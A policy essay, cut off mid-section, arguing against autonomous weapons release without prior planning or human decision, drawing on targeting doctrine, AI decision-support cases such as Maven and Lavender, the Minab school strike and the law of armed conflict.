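# Weapons Release Without Prior Planning or Human Involvement: The Case Against It

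## What release without a plan or a person means

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input once a person has switched them on. Some are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles, aircraft and other clearly military targets, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning and better sensors to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. Governments have been discussing limits on these weapons since 2014.

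One position in that discussion is that no weapon should ever be released at a target that a machine has found for itself when there is neither a prior human plan for the attack nor a human decision on the target. A wider version of this claim is that no release is acceptable without a human decision on the particular target, even if people planned the attack. Distinguishing the two requires defining "release", "plan" and "decision", because they refer to things people do at different times and often in different places.

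### The steps of an attack

Reduced to its bones, an attack runs like this:

1. Detect: a sensor or a lookout picks something out from the background.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out what it is, say a rocket launcher and not a lorry.
3. Select: this object, out of everything in view, becomes the target.
4. Approve: someone with the authority to permit the attack permits it.
5. Release: the weapon commits to the target. A gun fires, a bomb drops, a drone starts its final dive.
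6. Assess: people or sensors check what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

Weapons release is the fifth step. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the sequence differently, using a seven-part cycle for attacks at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Finding, fixing and tracking correspond roughly to detection and identification, "target" covers selection and approval, and "engage" includes release.

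Release differs from activation, which is the moment when a person switches on or launches a system that may later attack without further approval. With an ordinary bomb, the two happen at almost the same time. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then destroys a target by diving into it. The crew activates it by launching it, but release comes later, when the dive begins. In between, a truck can drive off and a bus can pull up in its place without anyone watching.

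### Planned and unplanned attacks

NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has two methods of targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets the staff already know exist, and it has six phases. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first decides which sets of targets may enter the process. Analysts locate and describe a candidate and put it on a list. Others check how accurate and current the intelligence is. The next step, validation, is to determine whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The staff rank the remaining targets against the commander's aims and weigh the likely harm to civilians, and the commander approves a final list in order of priority. The crew that carries out the strike must still obtain "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is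 the target on the list.

Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for that planning process. The staff may have known of a target but been unable to find it, passed it over during planning, or not anticipated it. They apply the same criteria through a shorter, less formal process and, according to US joint doctrine from 2018, may not describe such targets in the same detail. The commander with the authority to engage approves the attack, but in a sudden firefight the people shooting decide.

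Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ only in how much time there is to plan, so either can be used against buildings or vehicles. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* says that most mobile targets can go through the deliberate process if there is time to add them to a plan. An attack can therefore be "unplanned" without being lawless or thoughtless. Crews routinely attack targets of opportunity under criteria that their commanders set in advance, and neither the narrow nor the wide claim is an objection to that. The objection is to running the shorter, dynamic process without people.

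### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The most cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track and prioritize targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

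Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A type of target does not count, even one as exact as a single model of tank. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer selects six particular tanks by a river for it to attack, but autonomous if the officer tells it to look for tanks of that model.

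The "fire and forget" missile, whose seeker locks on to a target only after launch, is hard to classify. The Pentagon classifies it as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends on where and when the crew fires, and the same missile fired into a crowded area could behave like an autonomous one.

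*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the 2023 edition also replaced "human operator" with "operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. The wording may change again, because in June 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, uses nearly the same core definition but adds what triggers the weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensors pick up something that fits a generalised target profile, which is a stored description such as the shape, heat pattern or radar signal of a type of vehicle. This worries the ICRC because the user knows the profile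 but cannot know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, and Sari would also exclude them, because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not choose among possible targets. Both definitions exclude decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets to people but does not apply force itself.

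A looser vocabulary describes the person's place in the "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it, and with a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first arrangement roughly to the semi-autonomous category and the second to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The directive still counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Having a chance to stop an attack is different from deciding to make it, because the weapon can attack while the supervisor is looking at another screen.

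The same hardware can be used under more than one of these arrangements, so the label describes how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each engagement, which would put the human in the loop. Official US thinking may be moving towards less human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine that treats the human in the loop as current practice and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.

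### Four kinds of attack

Two questions sort the cases. Did people plan the attack? And did a person decide on the particular target?

| | A person decided on the particular target | No person decided on the particular target |
|---|---|---|
| **People planned the attack** | A preplanned air strike on a bridge from an approved list | A loitering munition that a crew sends to a set area with a target profile |
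| **Nobody planned the attack** | A crew that spots a target of opportunity and attacks it | A machine that comes upon a target of opportunity and attacks it by itself |

The narrow claim is an objection only to the bottom right cell, where the machine acts alone on a target of opportunity. The wide claim is an objection to the loitering munition as well. Neither applies to the left-hand column, where the ordinary law of war applies and people can be right or wrong about their targets.

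Most of the disagreement is about the loitering munition, partly because armed forces already own such weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s, flies to an area its crew has marked out, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of known hostile signatures. It dives on a match without further human confirmation. Another reason is that each side can describe the case truthfully in its own favour. One side can say that the weapon is not out of control, because people chose the kind of target, the area and the time of launch. The other can say that nobody chose the particular radar or checked at the time what was beside it.

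The Phalanx belongs in the same cell. Its crew switches it on against one category of object around one ship, and it then searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement. Taken literally, the wide claim rules it out. Anyone who holds that claim must either accept that sailors should wait for a human decision while a missile closes on them, or make an exception for defence against incoming weapons. The Pentagon's procedures include a similar exception. Other autonomous weapons need senior review, but a system is exempt if an operator supervises it, it defends a base or crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack, and it targets only equipment.

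Neither the Pentagon's definition nor the ICRC's depends on whether anyone planned the attack. Both classify the whole right-hand column as "autonomous". The official definitions therefore already make the distinction the wide claim needs, but not the further one the narrow claim needs. This also makes news reports hard to classify. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find, select and strike targets with no operator involved after launch. That description fits both right-hand cells, and we would need to know what instructions the crew gave the munition beforehand to tell which one applies.

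Real operations also blur the cells. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. A person chose that formation, so the attack starts in the top left cell. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, they are doing something very close to what the Harpy does, and the directive does not settle whether that person's choice still covers the attack.

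### What "self-identified" can mean

To call a target "self-identified" is to say that the machine found it. That can mean two quite different things.

In the weaker sense, the machine finds a target in a category that people chose. The Harpy, for example, finds radars with signatures that its makers and users decided could be attacked. In the stronger sense, the machine also chooses the category. It might infer from the movements of delivery vans that they were supplying the enemy, and start treating them as targets even though no person had designated vans as targets.

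Most discussion of autonomous weapons assumes the weaker sense, and Sari thinks this is right for now. To run the entire selection process alone, from discovering a target to validating it, a weapon would need on-board computing close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider network, and an ability to judge how far to trust a source. Current machine learning cannot reliably reproduce that judgement. Even headquarters, with far more computing power and time, have automated only separate tasks. The best-known candidate for such a weapon is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a United Nations panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020. Sari finds nothing in the panel's account to show that the drone developed or validated targets itself.

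His argument shows that no deployed weapon can do the whole job properly, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that does the job badly. Quality control and legal validation are the demanding parts of the process, so a machine that skipped them could assemble new categories of target with much less computing power.

The stronger sense can only belong in the bottom right of the table, because a plan of attack has to specify what to attack. But a machine can end up there without inventing a category of target. Suppose a unit launches an armed drone to watch a road. The drone carries a stored profile for enemy tanks, and its software permits it to fire. A tank appears unexpectedly, and the drone attacks it. As with the Harpy, people chose the category and the machine found the instance, but nobody had planned an attack on that road that day. The narrow claim forbids this kind of attack, which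 doesn't require speculative technology.

The patrol drone and the Harpy differ in how much people settled beforehand: the area, the length of time, and some reason to expect these targets there and not others. Each of these is a matter of degree. A crew could mark out an area the size of a province and leave the weapon in the air for as long as its fuel lasts. If the limits are loose enough, there is effectively no plan, and the attack moves from the top right cell to the bottom right without any change in the machine. A defender of the narrow claim has to say roughly where that happens, or any launch order would count as prior planning. A defender of the wide claim doesn't have to draw that line, but does have to address the Phalanx.

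### The dispute over "identify" and "select"

Governments have had the same trouble drafting a definition. States discuss these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's working text of June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and linked components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator taking part. "Engage" means to use force and has caused little trouble, but states have been adding and removing "identify" and "select" in drafts for years.

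Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in the group's records. It can mean only detecting that something is there. It can also mean confirming that an object is the one target a person had in mind or, in the now dominant sense, matching sensor data against a stored profile. Some delegates use it for building that profile, which people do before activation. Others mean the legal judgement that an object is a military objective. A state that wants machines kept out of "identification" may therefore be asking for a major restriction or almost none, depending on which sense it means.

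"Select" can be read broadly or narrowly. In 2015 the ICRC defined it broadly, as searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. On the narrow reading, it means only choosing to attack one object rather than another. In 2018 the United Kingdom separated detection from selection and argued that the Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not select them by any reasoning of its own. Under the ICRC's definition, the Phalanx does select its targets.

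The wording of the drafts has changed accordingly. In 2019 the group agreed on "identification, selection or engagement". A text of August 2024 joined the three verbs with "and", and one of November 2024 used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" because, in the chair's view, selecting includes identifying. Some states objected that the two are distinct phases of targeting. The ICRC, reversing its 2015 position, proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a pre-determined target profile. The text of December 2025 restored the verb without the proposed definition.

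Joining the three functions with "and" or "or" changes which weapons count as autonomous. If a weapon must perform all three alone, a state can take it out of the definition by having someone tap "approve" on whatever the machine proposes. If one function is enough, the definition includes homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. Sari takes seriously the concern that human approval could be a formality, but does not think "or" solves the problem. He would read "select" broadly and then ask which parts of selection people carry out before activation and which they leave to the machine.

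That seems the better question, and the narrow and wide claims differ on it. The group has moved some way towards it. Under the June 2026 text, a system is not autonomous if the people behind the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets", but it is still autonomous if people determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between six particular tanks and a model of tank.

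### Three rules of the law of war

Arguments for and against both claims draw on three rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, other military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is a military objective. The treaty text places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it is not obvious who that would be when a machine attacks a target of opportunity by itself.

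## Helping to choose targets and deciding to fire

Most of the software that armed forces now use in targeting searches, compares and ranks, but never fires anything. A person decides whether to attack, so neither the narrow nor the wide claim is an objection to this software. But that person adds little if they approve everything on the screen.

### What decision-support systems do

Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as intricate decision trees and recent ones as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. Their work in targeting consists of discovery, matching, corroboration and ranking.

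Discovery means finding possible targets. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures, and language software searches intercepted messages. Some systems also infer targets, and may flag a man because his daily movements resemble those of people the army already suspects. That resemblance is much weaker evidence than a picture of a tank.

Matching compares what the sensors found with what the staff are looking for. Clearview AI, an American company, has offered Ukraine a facial recognition system that compares a photograph with billions of images from the internet. Wood and colleagues note that the system's overall reliability is unclear.

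Corroboration means checking whether other sources agree. NDTV reported that, under the US targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI is expected to do this by comparing data from several platforms.

Ranking puts the candidate targets in order, and planning tools may then suggest a weapon. The order affects which targets people look at, since software that sets priorities influences what its users see and concentrate on, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

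AI support can also protect civilians. Some commentators suggest using it to map critical infrastructure, so that planners can better estimate what else a bomb would damage. After a strike, it can help analysts assess what the weapon hit. Blanchard and Bruun think that using AI to set the overall aims of a campaign is still more an aspiration than a practice.

None of these systems applies force, so the usual definitions of autonomous weapons leave them out. A person must make at least one decision before the software's output leads to an explosion. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, he is harmed only if somebody believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake will attack him unless something stops it.

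The classification matters in practice because states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must review whether new weapons are lawful before using them. It is unclear whether this duty covers software that only advises. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that it does if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how people use weapons.

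### Why draw the line at release

Any stage of targeting can go wrong, but one reason to care more about release than about earlier stages is that it often cannot be undone. Before release, an analyst who notices a wrong name on a target list can delete it, and one who distrusts an old photograph can ask for a new one. Some weapons can still be aborted after release, but an unguided bomb cannot, and neither can a drone that loses its radio link and finishes its dive alone.

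Release is also the last moment when the attacker can meet the legal duties. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so it isn't met until someone or something has identified that person or object. Proportionality has to come after verification, because weighing civilian harm against a target's military value is pointless if the target may have none. Staff can do much of this work days ahead, but their checks won't account for a family that moves in afterwards.

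The other reason is that an armed force can assign the decision to release a weapon to a named person. Dozens of people may contribute to a strike, including the engineers who trained the software and the officers who set its priorities. Blanchard and Bruun discuss this as the "many hands problem". The force could name someone responsible for the training data, but that person would not know which strikes the data affected. Whoever orders a release knows which strike it is, and the force can log that person's name, the time and what was on the screen.

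The person who decides to fire can be someone other than the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a bomb on a set of coordinates often cannot judge the target and relies on the commander who approved it. Drawing the line at release means that a person must have decided on this specific target and must still be able to call off the attack until the weapon is released.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who was the principal attack planner for the coalition's air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, makes a similar distinction in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He separates AI that supports the kill chain, the process of identifying and striking a target, from AI that controls it. He cares about whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016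 to 2019, makes the practical case for AI support, saying his staff collected far more information than they had analysts to process. Ross Coffman, another retired general, illustrates AI control with a sensor that detects movement and a weapon that then fires automatically. He says America's adversaries are developing this, though he names no particular system.

Deptula's distinction is about who controls the outcome, which is not quite the same as who gives the order. Software with no connection to any weapon could still control the kill chain if people approved all of its proposals.

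### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System is the largest publicly known case of AI support in targeting. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. The current system, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposed how that unit should attack and with what munitions.

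The air war against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 38 days. Stanley later said that the US had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in that time (Breaking Defense, 2026). In a sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi, he gave a figure of over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the statement is authentic. Common Dreams quotes the passage, in which Stanley credits a government version of Grok that the Pentagon uses inside Maven. Grok is a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

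His figures work out to about one target every three minutes for the four days, and one every four minutes over the whole war. Each decision could have taken longer than three minutes, because many officers work in parallel and the staff may have approved much of the list before the war began. If every review took an hour, 21 people reviewing at any given moment could have kept up.

The statement carries more weight than a conference speech because it was made under oath, but it gives only the number of munitions and targets, not how long anyone spent on review. Stanley's word for what Grok did is "enabled", which could mean that it found targets, ranked them or summarised reports about them.

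Press accounts of the language models' role also conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, also part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude does not directly create targets. A Pentagon official said in the NDTV report that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". These statements could all be true if "suggest", "create" and "select" refer to different steps. Diplomats have also had trouble with the ambiguity of "identify".

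### Habsora and Lavender

Israel's targeting software in Gaza has drawn heavier criticism, partly because insiders have described how little time they spent on review. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends targets from combined intelligence. Officers formally authorise each strike, but Blanchard and Bruun note reports that the army has set up the system to work in rapid cycles, with as few obstacles as possible between a recommendation and an attack.

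Lavender reportedly marks people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, officers early in the war spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly used mobile phone data to alert operators when a target they had already chosen was at a given location.

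The Israel Defense Forces denied this account. They said they do not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the officers' account is specific but anonymous and only the army's logs could show how long the reviews took. In both accounts a person approved each target, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is over whether that approval was a meaningful check.

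### The Minab school

On the first day of the war with Iran, US air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

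The accounts agree that the military's record of the site was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which follows a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had for years shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that the project to replace it is years late.

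People also seem to have skipped checks that could have caught the error. Intelligence officers should update old records from recent imagery. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", the military ignored repeated warnings to do this, even though the target-development platform contained alerts. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

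It is harder to say how much AI contributed. Investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on it among the causes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* adds that Central Command's staff apparently expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack, or even that AI first proposed the school as a target. A person could have put the school on a target list by hand using only the old database entry.

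On this evidence, people were involved in the weapons release at Minab. They attacked based on a bad record, and may have trusted a tool to do a job that its maker says was never its responsibility. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) called this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a criticism of the people involved.

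Opponents of autonomous weapons should therefore be careful about using Minab as an argument. It is good evidence that human approval alone does not protect civilians. But a machine attacking on its own from the same record would have had no more reason to stop, and no person who could notice a playground would have been involved.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Several targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. Software that only raises doubts is much safer than software that proposes targets, because a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, while a wrongly proposed target can get people killed.

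### When approval takes seconds

The obvious objection to drawing the line at weapons release is that human approval can be a formality. If an officer approves a target after twenty seconds, knowing only what the software displays, the software has in effect chosen the target. A system classified as decision support then functions as an autonomous weapon with a short delay.

Blanchard and Bruun accept that this can happen and call such systems "de facto" autonomous weapons. They say it happens because speed leaves people less time to find better information, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt) makes them less inclined to look for it.

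Giving officers more time would only partly answer the objection. Decision-support software is useful because it leaves things out, but an officer cannot weigh what it omits. Even if every statement in a well-presented file is true, an officer could spend an hour on it and still be choosing from what the software selected.

The technical difference between a system that gives advice and one that uses force can also be small. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that it automatically cues a weapon for the user. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can change a setting to switch it from manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, to "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself.

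Blanchard and Bruun still think the categories are worth having, because the two kinds of system go wrong in different ways. Their comparison comes to this:

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the process | Carrying out the attack | Most stages, including target development and damage assessment |
| Role in the decision | Applies a general human decision to a particular target | Informs a person, who decides on the particular target |
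| How an error causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person believes the output and acts on it |
| When people assess legality | Before activation | While using the output |
| Main worry | Users cannot foresee or control what happens after activation | Users approve recommendations passively |
| Safeguards | Limits on target type, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon | Procedures that let users challenge, correct or disregard the output |

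One possible reply to the objection is that a twenty-second approval is a failure of procedure, which a better procedure can fix by giving the reviewer more time, a second source and the power to say no. These safeguards don't help when a weapon is already in the air, searching for targets with nobody watching.

Calling an approval hollow also implies that a proper one was possible. If we dropped the distinction between helping to choose targets and deciding to fire because some approvals are hollow, an army that reviewed its targets carefully would count as doing the same thing as an army that had dismissed all its reviewers. The careful army would then have less reason to keep reviewing them.

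I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it is expensive.

Armed forces buy targeting software largely for speed, and every serious check slows the process. If a commander agrees that people should check the software's recommendations but sets a pace that makes checking impossible, human approval becomes a formality. The distinction between helping to choose targets and deciding to fire protects people only where approval involves a real check, and including a human approver on an organisation chart does not establish that it does.

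### Testing whether the decision is real

An investigator could find out whether an approval did any work by asking four questions about it.

1. Did the person have enough time? The answer depends on the target. Seconds may be all there is when a missile is approaching a ship, but a building that has stood for years can usually wait an hour. At Minab the reported hurry came from the pace of the campaign, since the school was not going anywhere.

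2. Did the person have information that did not come from the software? A fresh image would count, and so would a call to an analyst who knows the area. Two displays that draw on the same database are one source, and if the database is wrong they will agree with each other.

3. Could the person refuse? A reviewer needs the authority to stop an attack because of a doubt, without first having to prove the software wrong. If silence counts as consent, or if the unit has a daily quota of targets to approve, that authority exists mostly on paper.

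4. Does the unit keep a record of refusals? If a system is wrong in one case in ten, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, a careful review of 1,000 nominations should produce something like 100 refusals. A unit that refused three of them probably wasn't reviewing much. A very low number could also mean that the software is unusually good, and there is a way to tell. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans. An army could do the same with false targets, well away from any live weapon, and count how many its reviewers approve.

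## What the law of war asks of whoever decides on an attack

Additional Protocol I, which contains most of the treaty rules on targeting, requires people to make certain judgements before and during an attack, though it does not mention autonomous weapons or require a person to choose each target. The legal case against releasing a weapon without prior planning or human involvement is that nobody makes those judgements when a machine comes across a target by itself.

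### The judgements and their timing

The argument rests on three articles, which the ICRC takes as its starting point:

| Article | What the attacker has to judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Is this a combatant or a military objective, or is it a civilian or a civilian object? | At all times |
| 51(4) | Is the attack aimed at a specific military objective, with a weapon that can be aimed at one and whose effects the attacker can limit? | When choosing the weapon and ordering the attack |
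| 51(5)(b) | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage? | Before the attack |
| 57(2)(a) | Does everything feasible point to a lawful target, and which weapon and method would put civilians at least risk? | While planning or deciding |
| 57(2)(b) | Has anything come to light that would make the attack unlawful? If so, the attacker must cancel or suspend it. | Until it is too late to stop |
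| 57(3) | Which of several targets offering a similar advantage would endanger civilians least? | When there is a choice |

Some of these answers go out of date. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front meets that definition during the trip, but not after they return it.

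Proportionality depends on what the attacker expects. If a commander expects to kill twenty civilians for a trivial gain, the attack is unlawful even if all twenty turn out to be away from home. A commander who made a careful estimate does not break the rule if the attack causes a death that nobody could have foreseen.

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers on both sides of the debate think that somebody fits this description even when a machine attacks a target of opportunity by itself. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duties could realistically concern only senior commanders. The United Kingdom's military manual now extends them to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy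 and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that no rule requires human judgement in targeting, but he too thinks the phrase covers whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle. The ICRC likewise holds that a human always makes the decision to launch. The person who switched the weapon on therefore had a duty to make the judgements in the table, whether or not they did.

### States outside the treaty

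The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. They include the countries that make the Phalanx, the Harpy and the Kargu-2, and states on both sides of the 2026 war with Iran.

Customary law still binds states that have not joined a treaty. It consists of rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires them to. The ICRC's study of customary law lists a matching rule for every article in the table. Jensen disagrees with the ICRC about human judgement but agrees that the precautions in Article 57(2) apply to every state that uses weapons.

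### The ICRC's argument from possible strikes

The ICRC starts from these duties and works towards limits on the weapons. Its reasoning has five steps.

1. The duties fall on people. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that determination over.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where.
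3. After activation, the weapon attacks without further human involvement, so the user has to make the legal assessment by then. The ICRC accordingly treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this to the law on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine.
4. Since the user cannot assess the actual strike, they must assess every possible one. Each must be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for changes that are reasonably foreseeable.
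5. Nobody can do this for an open-ended set of strikes. The user has to make the set smaller by limiting the weapon's targets, area, time and situation of use.

The fourth step is workable because it refers to foreseeable changes. Without that limit, it would rule out almost any weapon, since something can always go wrong. A gunner who has checked a street is not at fault if a child runs into it while the shell is in the air.

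The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Their status rarely changes between launch and strike, whereas a hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, but a truck carrying fleeing civilians can look identical to a utility truck that soldiers have taken over.

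It is much harder to judge whether a person may lawfully be attacked than whether an object may. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy may be attacked while doing so, but one who steals them for personal gain may not, and a sensor could record the same movements in both cases. A fighter can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by being wounded or by surrendering. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

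The limits on area and time follow from the same reasoning, since more can change in six hours than in ten minutes, and more in a province than in a valley. The limit on situations restricts the weapon to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Without this limit, the user would have to predict who will be near a target that nobody has found yet.

### Why an attack without a plan fails

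The narrow claim needs a way to tell when a launch order is too loose to count as a plan, and this test helps provide one. On the ICRC's reasoning, an order is a plan if its limits let the person who gives it judge the strikes that could foreseeably follow. If the area is too large or the time too long for that judgment, the attack is legally unplanned, even if it was documented in detail beforehand.

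In the earlier example, a unit sends an armed drone to watch a road, with a stored profile for enemy tanks. If the soldiers know who uses the road, have reason to expect enemy armour there and will recall the drone after half an hour, they have made a plan, even if it took them five minutes. If they know nothing about the road, they cannot tell what will match the profile. The ICRC regards activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off as an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51(4) forbids. It compares using a weapon with unforeseeable effects to blind firing. Launching the drone without that knowledge would be unlawful even if it found only tanks.

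An unplanned attack is also hard to justify under the rule of proportionality, which requires the attacker to weigh civilian harm against a concrete and direct military advantage. Several states assess that advantage across an attack as a whole. Destroying one radar may achieve little alone but a great deal as part of an operation to break through the enemy's air defences. The ICRC accepts this reasoning where the strikes belong together and the operation is a finite event with defined limits. A machine that attacks whatever it comes across is not part of any such operation. Each of its strikes must therefore be justified separately, but at launch nobody knows what it will strike.

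This second objection depends more on the setting. Destroying an enemy tank nearly always has some military value, and in an empty desert there may be no civilian harm to weigh against it, but someone has to know that the desert is empty.

### Sari on verification

The ICRC wants the user to complete the legal assessment at activation. Sari argues that this is the wrong moment for at least one duty, the duty to verify the target. He divides verification into four elements:

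- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective;
- individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that the other three steps were about.

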